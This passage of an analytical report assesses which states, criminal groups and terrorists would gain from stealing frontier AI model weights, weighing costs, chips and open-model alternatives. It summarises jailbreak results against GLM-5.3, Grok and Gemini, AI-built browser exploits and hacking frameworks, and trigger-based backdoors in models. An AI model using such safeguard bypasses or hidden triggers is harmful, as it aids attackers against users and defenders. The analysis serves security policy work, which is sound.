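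A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his application for a government talent programme in Shanghai. But the judge saw no sign at trial that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

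Ding's theft convictions stand, though he is appealing. He was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding's case is good evidence that someone starting an AI company in China wanted American secrets, but it does little to show that the state sent him. His choice of files also makes sense for a country short of chips, because a way of getting more out of thousands of chips might still be useful now, whereas model weights from 2023 would be almost worthless.

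### When methods are worth more than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study the theft of what they call algorithmic insights, which are new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include how to arrange a model's layers, how to train it further after its first long round of training, and how to run it on fewer chips. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without further research, while a stolen insight has no immediate use but can be applied to one new model after another.

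Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This method made language models much more useful. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would not have had a finished model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

The report also allows a rough estimate of the benefit of such methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Suppose a Chinese company's methods are six months behind an American rival's. Half a year of progress at that rate is a factor of about √3, so stealing all the rival's methods would have the same effect as having about 1.7 times as much computing power for each new model, until the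 methods became public or something better replaced them.

That would not erase a tenfold shortage of chips. The company would need methods about two years ahead of its rival's to make up the difference (3 to the power of 2.1 is 10), and stealing the rival's methods can only help it catch up. Some methods also work better with more computing power, so the rival would benefit more from them.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and the heads of its researchers. Some are simple enough to explain in conversation. The 20 experts consulted for the RAND report rated spying on people and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A full set of training software is harder to steal because it can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

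China is unusually well placed to use what it steals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to follow it. Chinese companies have all three, though they are short of computing power. They can also get many methods legally, by reading papers or hiring people from American companies. The methods most worth stealing are ones that competitors are unlikely to discover or hear about soon. For a state that wants to keep building better models for years, a few of these could easily be worth more than the weights of one model.

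### The United States as a thief

The United States would gain little ability from stealing a Chinese model unless a Chinese company had pulled ahead in some field. Some Chinese models are closed, and American intelligence agencies can presumably mount the most demanding operations too. But American companies have better models, so the best alternative to a stolen Chinese model is usually an American one.

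The agencies might have better reasons to steal a model that the Chinese army had retrained for its own use. With the weights, they could look for mistakes that the army doesn't know about. The public version of Kimi or Qwen would help, but retraining might have removed some weaknesses and added others. Chinese methods could also be worth stealing, since a shortage of chips pushes companies to find ways of using fewer. Many of those methods are already public, though, because Chinese companies publish so many of their models.

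### Why no Chinese theft of weights has come to light

China may have had little reason to steal weights, or it may have stolen them without anyone noticing. The lack of a public case does little to settle the matter. If someone starts with a 50% estimate that China has stolen a frontier model, and such a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a public case should lower the estimate only to 44%. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 80%, the estimate should fall to 17%. A careful intelligence service is probably closer to the first case. Even Ding, who was not a professional spy, could still download the stolen files to his own computer 19 months after he began copying them.

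The behaviour of Chinese companies is more informative evidence, and it suggests that the leading ones did not have the newest American weights. A company that held Claude's weights could have produced as many answers as it liked on its own chips. It would not have needed thousands of fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax would have had no reason to rush to a new Claude model the day after its release. If Moonshot had been able to learn from an unguarded copy of Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 would probably have done better at attacking Chrome.

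It applies less to Chinese intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model from their own country's companies because every extra user would make discovery more likely. But that secrecy would limit the gain to the services' own hackers and analysts, and China's AI industry would benefit little.

Weak incentives explain the lack of reported thefts well enough for ordinary released models, but not for Mythos Preview. It was probably ahead of every free model for at least six months and could do things that defenders were not ready for, so China had good reason to want it in the spring of 2026. Either Anthropic's security held, China preferred to spend its best hackers' time on something else, or China already has a copy.

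## States without strong AI companies

Most governments have no AI company near the frontier, but they can download models such as Kimi or GLM. Russia, Iran and North Korea have skilled hackers but few advanced chips, and American companies don't sell them access to closed models. Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates can buy both chips and access. Allies of the United States can use closed models lawfully, sometimes before the public can. Russia, Iran and North Korea therefore have the most reason to steal weights, mainly those of unreleased models and mainly for a few secret uses.

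### What Russian companies build on

Many people describe Russian AI as Chinese AI with a Russian name, which was mostly true in 2025. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five companies' models and traced four of them to Alibaba's Qwen. The developers of two of those four confirm this in their own papers.

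| Model | Company | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM (2025) | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | Yandex's own report |
| T-pro 2.0 (2025) | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | T-Bank's own paper |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen2.5-32B | Newspaper's tests |
| BerryLM | Wildberries | Qwen | Newspaper's tests |
| GigaChat | Sber | Trained from scratch | Sber and the newspaper's tests |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (2026) | Yandex | Trained from scratch | Yandex's own report |

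Sber's developers say that China's DeepSeek V3 inspired GigaChat's design, but *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes models trained from scratch for Russian, not built on someone else's weights.

The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* claims that Russian companies can adapt existing models but can't train their own from scratch. In November 2026, however, Yandex published a model that it had trained from scratch (last row of the table). The whole project took about six months, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026). The model has 80 billion parameters, one thirty-fifth as many as Kimi K3. In Yandex's own tests, it scored 86.5% on Russian facts, compared with 83.2% for a larger DeepSeek model, but only 79.0% on English trivia, compared with DeepSeek's 89.4%. Russia can evidently make a good small model for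 Russian speakers, but such a model can't replace the best open models.

T-Bank says that starting from Qwen cuts costs by up to 90%, according to the Russia Program. Most of the resulting model's ability also comes from Qwen. *T-pro 2.0*, by T-Bank's Gen-T Team (2025), reports that on a test of Russian olympiad mathematics, the Qwen model the team started from solved 53% of the problems and T-pro solved 54%. Sber's GigaChat 2 Max solved 14%. That comparison is a little unfair to Sber, because the test favors models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, as Qwen and T-pro do. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 11%.

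Russian businesses also use foreign open models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, Qwen and DeepSeek handled about 35% of the text in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, handled another 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Yandex's own models handled 54%, and some of those may have been built on Qwen. People in the industry told the newspaper Kommersant that Chinese models are cheaper and, under sanctions, easier to pay for.

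### What state hackers and spies use

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found a program that stole data from government officials' computers and used an AI model to write its commands. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The program reached the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, through Hugging Face's online service, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls this the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack. A mid-sized free model was good enough because turning a short description into a few Windows commands is easy.

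State hackers use closed models too. CyberScoop reports that one North Korean group consulted Google's Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical help, and that an Iranian group used it to research targets. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, one of several operations it had disrupted (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). So these groups can get accounts with American companies, at least until they are detected. For the most sensitive work, an account is a weaker alternative to stealing weights than it seems, because the company can read the requests and report them to the victims.

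These examples are a skewed sample because Google can see what people do with Gemini, but outsiders can't see what a hacker does with Kimi on his own machine. Open models probably account for more state hacking than the public record suggests.

Less secret work may need only a weak model. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that a contractor for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, planned a chatbot for searching news reports and restricted files. It would have had 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later. The contractor chose Meta's Llama 2, a free model from 2023, and gave up on the project in autumn 2025, by which time far better models were free. Getting the best model was clearly not the priority. The documents leaked because hackers broke into the contractor, and a state that gave stolen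 weights to such a company would risk having them leaked in the same way.

### Enough chips for a team, too few for a country

Russia is badly short of computing power. bne IntelliNews estimates the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while four American companies planned to spend at least $635 billion on capital projects in 2026. It reports that unofficial imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Estimates of Russia's total data-centre capacity range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, while a single xAI site near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts.

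A shortage on this scale rules out offering a large stolen model to the whole country. T-pro runs on one H100 chip and serves about 20 people at a time, so 16 chips could serve about 320. The user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 somewhat better chips handled only 54 requests at once, and slowly. He had not tuned his setup well, but the difference explains why Russian companies put so much effort into small models. In a report cited by Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026), the Valdai Club, a Moscow think tank, says Chinese models have the same appeal, because Russian companies could learn from their developers' experience of running AI on mixed and limited hardware.

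A state could get around the shortage by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one. T-pro's developers did this legally with a much larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3. But generating four billion tokens of answers with a stolen Claude would take ten months at the 147 tokens a second that the K3 user achieved. Better software and more chips would shorten that considerably, but the work would still use up part of the stolen model's lead, and the state could have used Kimi to generate answers from the first day.

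A small secret team needs only two to four servers, usually with eight AI chips each, to run a model the size of K3. Even the dozens of servers that reached Russia in 2026 could hold several copies. Iran and North Korea probably have fewer chips than Russia, but a government that wants 32 chips for its best hackers can very likely get them.

### Whether a hacking team justifies a theft

A state without strong AI companies would most plausibly use stolen weights to help a team look for unknown flaws in software. Such a team needs few chips or people and can work in secret, and a slightly better model may find flaws that a weaker one would miss.

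Stealing the weights looks feasible for a capable state. Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, EconoTimes' second-hand account of a December 2026 Financial Times story. If the levels work like RAND's, such defences should stop a well-known criminal group but not the operations RAND classes as OC4, which many intelligence agencies can mount.

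Suppose an attempt to steal a model costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. For the theft to break even on average, the stolen model must be worth $40 million more to the agency than a free one. At $500,000 per method of breaking into Chrome, it would have to find 80 more methods than the free model within a few months. The agency could instead buy 80 methods for the same $40 million, if it could find willing sellers.

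For a model that is already on sale, 80 flaws seems too many to expect. By December 2026 free models could turn published fixes into attacks and do about as well on simulated networks as the best closed model of June. A closed model would still save time and succeed more often, but the team could make up some of the difference by running a free model more. Finding 80 seems more plausible with an unreleased model. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a few weeks. Most were probably worth far less than $500,000 each, and prices would fall if good flaws became common, but a spy agency with the same head start might well have found 80 it could use. Russia, which is at war, might also value one well-timed break-in at far more than the market price.

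North Korea is a harder case because its hackers steal money for the state. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. $40 million is small next to that, and a stolen model would pay for itself if it added a 3% chance of another theft that size. But the cost is also higher than $10 million, because the hundred specialists who would spend a year on an AI company could be robbing exchanges instead. Many North Korean operations begin by deceiving someone, and free models can already write convincing job offers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports on Chinese and North Korean hackers who use AI to pose as recruiters, among other things. North Korea would probably do better to keep robbing exchanges, unless it found an easy way into an AI company.

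### The case that these states gain the most

The opposite view is that these states would seem to gain more from stealing a model because they can't build a comparable one themselves. Chinese companies could match the stolen model on their own within months, but Russia could not.

A state whose own models are weak gains less from stealing a frontier model than its lag suggests, because it can already download a near-frontier model for free. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, estimates that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones, according to Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. He may be understating the gap, since GigaChat is Sberbank's own model. If he is right and models everywhere gain 14 points a year, a stolen American model would be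 worth 84 point-months over GigaChat (its lead in points, added up over the months until GigaChat reaches the same level), but only 21 over a free model that is six months behind.

A state like Russia has less reason than China to steal frontier weights today, but its reasons could grow much faster if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. China would still have its newest models and would lose little. Russia would have only the last free models and whatever its own companies could add, so its gain from a theft might rise.

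Russia seems unlikely to leap ahead by using a stolen model for AI research, as a lagging country does in Banerjee's scenario. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said that the winner is now whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*.

There is little sign that these states have tried to steal model weights. As of February 2026, Google had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. The attempts to copy its models came from private companies and researchers. These findings are consistent with states having little motive, but also with the best hackers being careful enough to avoid detection.

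### Distrust of Chinese models

A government may not want to rely on China for free models because it fears being cut off, suspects that the models contain hidden behaviour, or dislikes their politics. These concerns make free models less attractive, but they aren't enough on their own to make theft attractive.

Russia has reason to fear being cut off from foreign technology, since Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left within months of the invasion of Ukraine. But the Russia Program points out that nobody can switch off an open model once someone has downloaded it. A state that relies on open models still depends on developers to release newer ones, but stealing a model's weights wouldn't guarantee access to its successors either.

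Hidden behaviour is a better reason to worry about free Chinese models. A developer could train a model to write faulty code whenever it sees, say, the name of a certain ministry. Testing might never reveal this, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. But an American company could do the same to its own models, and might do so because it expected someone to steal them. Russia and Iran should therefore be at least as suspicious of a stolen American model as of a free Chinese one.

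Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie and found them full of Chinese propaganda and censorship (*Controlling information in the age of AI*). That matters to a newspaper or a democratic government, but the Kremlin is more likely to object to what an American model would write about Ukraine, and it would retrain either a Chinese or an American model.

Distrust of Chinese models could justify theft only for a state that won't use them, can't lawfully buy American ones, and has hackers capable of stealing one. Such a state is hard to name, and even it could use gpt-oss, which is American and free, though well behind the best models.

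### Gulf states and American allies

The Gulf states can buy the advanced chips that Russia lacks. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. At 16 chips per copy, 35,000 chips could hold more than 2,000 copies of Kimi K3. The Gulf states' national models, like Russia's, have mixed origins. Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon models from scratch but built K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, on Qwen. Some of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models started from Meta's Llama.

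A Gulf state that wants a better model can pay for access to one, but the American company selling it can see what its customers ask and may withhold its strongest hacking model. For private work, the state can run an open model on its own chips. The United Arab Emirates may well be able to attempt a theft, since it has hired former American intelligence staff as hackers before. But a stolen model's advantage over an open one would matter only for a small number of secret jobs, and the theft would put at risk the chip licences that these countries' AI plans depend on.

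American allies have even better access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the public couldn't use it. But lawful access can be cut off. The export controls of June 2026 made no exception for allies, and customers in allied countries lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks along with everyone else. An ally that keeps Chinese models out of sensitive work has few free models to fall back on, because four of the five best are Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

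Allies do spy on the United States. Jonathan Pollard, an American navy analyst, passed secrets to Israel in the 1980s. An ally might steal a model to learn how a weapon or intelligence system that depends on it could fail, since it couldn't get that information through a contract. But theft makes little sense as a way to get a useful model if the country can negotiate for guaranteed access or for a copy that runs in a data centre on its own soil. It would risk losing shared intelligence and military supplies to avoid a few weeks without Claude.

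### Buying weights from another thief

A state that can't or won't steal a model might buy a stolen one from a criminal group, an insider or another government.

A state that could steal the weights itself has little reason to pay much more for them than the theft would cost. If each attempt costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, a successful theft costs about $40 million on average, well below the $100 million or more that Banerjee suggests. Such a state might pay somewhat more to get the weights sooner and to avoid involving its own hackers. Most states that could afford a high price for secret weights can either steal them or buy access lawfully. Iran comes closest to a natural customer, since it can't buy from American companies and its hackers are probably less capable than Russia's, but it has few chips and not much money.

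Stolen weights are also hard to inspect before buying. A seller won't hand over the file until he is paid, and a demonstration proves little. If he claims to be selling Claude's weights, he could pass the buyer's questions to the real Claude through an ordinary account and present the answers as coming from his copy. He also can't prove that he won't sell another copy the next day. If he sells one to the buyer's enemy, the buyer loses much of the advantage it paid for.

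## Criminal groups

Criminals who want money have little reason to steal a frontier model for their own use. Free models and other people's accounts already help them commit fraud and break into poorly defended companies, and a better model would add little to their income. A gang would gain much more if it could use the model to find software flaws before anyone fixed them, or if it could sell the weights or hold them to ransom.

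### What criminals use now

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers have hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A framework is a program that runs a model as an agent, with hacking tools and a record of what it has already tried. Security testers developed these frameworks to check defences. The resellers offer closed models through accounts or API keys (codes that identify a paying customer's software) obtained by theft or fraud.

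The NCSC singled out a framework called Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, such frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. For now, they also set off many alarms.

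Some attackers don't use the best free models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said that older open models, such as DeepSeek's, work well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only vague instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. Groups that are satisfied with older open models probably wouldn't pay much for a stolen model six months ahead of the newest Kimi.

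Nobody knows how many criminals use open models and how many use resold access. Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI at all, and the security company Sophos (2026) thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can show.

### Free models and the market in criminal tools

Hackers began discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums within about a week of its release in June 2026. They were pleased at how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some criminals had been paying others for custom malicious models, stolen API keys and prompts that get past a model's refusals. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that these criminals could now use GLM-5.2 to make their own tools, including ones for phishing emails and fraud scripts.

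Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, said in June that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. He said this before the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported. But if a gang can't yet make full use of GLM-5.2, its main problem is a lack of skill, which a better model will not solve.

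Closed models remain useful to criminals too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's first year of data on misuse, writes that AI let people with little skill work at the level of much more capable attackers. They did this through ordinary access to Claude, without its weights. The firm notes that the most skilled attackers may be missing from this data because they may use open models to avoid being watched.

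Anthropic also found that the most dangerous of these users currently differ from the rest in the hacking techniques they ask for. As more attackers ask for the same techniques, Anthropic expects the difference to lie instead in the software they build around the model. If so, many gangs would gain more from better software of this kind than from a better model, and the software is much easier to get.

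### Safeguards that barely slow anyone down

Criminals might want stolen weights to avoid refusals, but this is a weak motive because open models refuse so little. In its July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, which hardly delayed the testers. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated network.

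Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. Simple methods got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The result comes from a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but it agrees with the two governments' results.

Other closed models seem easier to misuse than Claude. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which works on almost any request. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses once they know about them. A criminal can also use a resold account for a closed model to do programming that looks harmless, and an open model for whatever the closed one refuses. This combination is therefore often the best alternative to stolen weights.

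### What Epoch's Firefox study means for criminals

Epoch AI designed its October Firefox study to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 turn published fixes into password-stealing attacks, which cost about $1,000 each. They gave the model up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October.

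The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, mostly on preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. That is ten times RAND's largest budget for a lone professional, but a well-known criminal group could afford it, and others could then copy or buy the setup. Firefox now gets an update every week, so a gang that built a new attack for each one would spend about $52,000 a year, a modest expense for anyone who can turn stolen passwords into money.

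Neither Z.ai nor any other company that hosted GLM-5.3 refused or blocked the work. Epoch described the task as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Criminals may therefore not need their own chips.

The study also suggests that a stolen closed model could have helped criminals attack Chrome that month, which would have mattered because Chrome has far more users than Firefox. Epoch spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome and none succeeded, whereas the best closed models could already take full control of the affected part of Chrome for about half the flaws in ExploitBench. But Epoch warns that its failure is weak evidence, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only days later. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied partly on a flaw unknown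 to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so repeating them should be harder.

### Why a better model soon stops adding profit

Fraud and ransomware (locking up or stealing a victim's data and demanding payment) depend on finding many victims cheaply. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, that attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in October alone. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix and exploit it on systems where the fix hasn't been installed. Most cyberattacks use known flaws of this kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

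By a rough calculation, a better model adds little against weak targets. In the July tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. If each attempt costs $85 with either model, a successful break-in costs about $850 with Kimi K3 and $130 with a stolen closed model. A gang that collects $100,000 from each victim would therefore save less than 1% of that amount by using the stolen model.

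The result changes if the targets are well defended. If Kimi K3 succeeded only once in a thousand attempts and the closed model once in twenty, a break-in would cost $85,000 with Kimi K3 and $1,700 with the closed model. A gang would then have good reason to want the closed model, but it could also attack an easier target. Only gangs that pursue a few rich, well-defended companies lack that option.

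Many attacks don't depend on software flaws. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in through stolen or misused logins in 22% of cases, software flaws in 20% and phishing in 16%. They argue that attackers switch to whichever route is cheapest, so finding flaws more cheaply doesn't make attacks easier to the same degree. Software flaws rose to first place, at 31%, in Verizon's 2026 survey, according to the blog Hive Security (2026), but Sophos's 2026 report on ransomware ranks problems with logins and identity first.

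Cheap AI also makes small victims worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes a "long tail" of unusual systems that attackers used to ignore because each took too much work. The security company Irregular similarly argues in *Offense at Scale* that the hardest parts of an attack are becoming cheap enough to use on everyone. A low price matters more than top ability for this kind of crime, so a free model that anyone can host is hard to beat.

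The quality of criminals' models may matter more in the future than it does now, because criminals will face harder targets if victims fix their old weaknesses. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears away the brush.

### A model that finds new flaws before anyone is ready

Criminals have the strongest reason to steal a model if it can reliably find security flaws nobody knows about. These flaws have no fix yet, so even careful companies are exposed. Free models still fail at many difficult attacks. In October, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

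A gang that stole Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 might have been able to attack Windows computers before they received the latest fixes. Anthropic gave the model 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, and it built eight attacks that took full control of the computer. It finished them all within 18 hours, whereas Windows fixes typically take seven days to reach 90% of a company's computers. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's estimate that one person could process a month of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic also warned, according to SecurityWeek, that a real campaign would take further work. Epoch has not tested whether open models can build such attacks without source code.

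A gang could also sell the flaws it found. Pesoli and colleagues list the prices the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered in 2024 for working attacks based on unknown flaws: $5–7 million for iPhones, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. If a theft costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, a successful theft must bring in $4 million for the gang to break even. Two Chrome attacks sold at the top price would more than cover that and several months of rented chips. That return is far higher than the $300,000 in the invented example, which assumed that a gang would use the model for ordinary crime.

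These prices are for attacks that are exclusive, reliable and hard to detect, and a raw flaw is worth much less. Prices can also fall if too many attacks are for sale. The gang would also be competing with the developer's partners, who have the same model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview, so a gang that stole the model in April would have found many of the same flaws just as the fixes made them worthless.

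Defenders disagree about who has the advantage when they and attackers both have good models. Mozilla's security team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). They may both be right about different victims. Mozilla has a skilled team working on one product, while a hospital runs hundreds of products and can't easily shut any of them down for repairs. Outside help may also be scarce. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security companies can't keep up with demand, though others disagree.

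The advantage could also return with each new generation of models. On 1 December, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had not planted a flaw in that network, whereas The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 completed once in July, has a deliberate route for the attacker to find. If no free model can yet break into a network without such a route, stolen frontier weights would help a gang that wants well-defended victims, at least until a free model catches up.

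### What thieves have taken from AI companies

The known criminal thefts look more like attempts to get money and access than attempts to get weights. In the October break-ins at Fireworks AI, intruders reached digital keys and some incomplete models. These break-ins were part of a wave of attacks by criminals who wanted to hijack paid access to AI models and resell it. Another group of attackers targeted LiteLLM, a program that connects a company's software to AI models from several developers. Sophos reports that within 36 hours of a LiteLLM flaw becoming public, the attackers were using it to reach databases where companies stored their API keys.

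A thief can start selling access through a stolen API key immediately. The buyer gets the newest closed model, and because the developer runs it on its own chips, the thief needs neither chips nor engineers. If the developer cancels the key, the thief needs only another one. Stolen weights stay usable for longer, but a gang would have to spend tens of thousands of dollars a month on chips to sell access to a large model.

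### Ransom, resale and insiders

Free models aren't a direct substitute for stolen weights when the thief wants a ransom, because he doesn't have to run the model. He only needs the developer to prefer paying to having the weights published. If an attempt costs $1 million, one attempt in four succeeds, and one successful theft in four leads to payment, he breaks even on average with a ransom of $16 million. A large AI company could afford that, so the cost of the theft alone doesn't rule out extortion.

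Free models weaken the threat to publish stolen weights, because publication would give the public a model only some months ahead of the free ones. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model seem to have done their developers little harm. The threat would be much stronger if the stolen model were unreleased and could attack systems nobody had yet secured. But the developer would probably call in the government, and few gangs want an intelligence service looking for them. Even if it paid, the developer couldn't be sure that the thief had deleted every copy.

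Most gangs would find customer data more useful for extortion than model weights. The data is usually much smaller than a set of weights, and more employees need access to it. Private conversations can embarrass customers for years, while the threat to publish a model loses force as free models improve. A gang that had already broken into an AI company might also take the weights if they were easy to reach, but it could make a serious ransom demand without them.

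Selling the weights to a state would be harder than selling an attack on Chrome. A broker can test the attack on a computer, and published price lists give the seller some idea of what to ask. Someone selling weights has to find a government that wants them, prove that they are real and avoid being arrested or robbed, and the weights lose value in the meantime. Even after searching three months for a buyer, the gang in the invented example could still make a very large profit. A gang that already works with an intelligence service has the best chance of a sale, but the service would know that the gang had few other customers and might pay far less.

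Criminals could also pay an employee to take the weights. RAND's experts thought a well-known criminal group would probably manage this at an average technology company. An AI researcher with valuable shares would probably want millions of dollars to risk prison and their career, which is more than the $1 million such a group can spend on a whole operation. A contractor might sell a password for much less, but the group would still have to use it to reach the weights.

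Free models reduce what a gang can expect to earn from stolen weights, and therefore what it can offer an employee to steal them, but the employee still risks just as much. An employee with access who acts alone needs no bribe or team of hackers. Even a $1 million ransom might seem worthwhile to him, which probably makes him the criminal most likely to steal weights for money.

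## Terrorist groups

Terrorist groups have little reason to steal a frontier model for propaganda, translation or everyday planning, because free models do these well enough. A stolen model might matter to a group that wants a weapon able to kill thousands of people, but only if it solved a problem that free models can't. The evidence suggests that a stolen model is unlikely to do this for beginners but could for a well-funded group with trained scientists. Such groups are rare, and they would be more likely to download stolen weights that someone else had published than to break into an AI company.

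### What extremists use AI for

Supporters of Islamic State have used AI-generated newsreaders to present propaganda videos since at least 2024. A free model can already write the script for such a video or translate it into a dozen languages, and a slightly better script from a stolen frontier model would hardly win the group more recruits.

Some attackers have asked chatbots for practical help. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. The FBI treated the case more as a suicide than as terrorism. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI called that attack terrorism and said he had used an AI chat program to research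 explosives. Both men got their answers without stealing model weights, and neither case shows that AI made the attack possible.

Most groups could not afford to run a large stolen model. Nearly all of the forty European plots mentioned earlier cost less than $50,000, while renting the chips for a private copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 costs about $46,000 a month. A group with that budget could instead run a small free model on one computer, or pay a hosting company a few dollars to use a large one.

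### When a better model would help with a mass-casualty weapon

With a biological or chemical weapon, the value of a better model may come as a threshold, because a group that can't get past one essential step has no weapon at all. There are three possibilities:

- Free models already give as much useful help as any model can.
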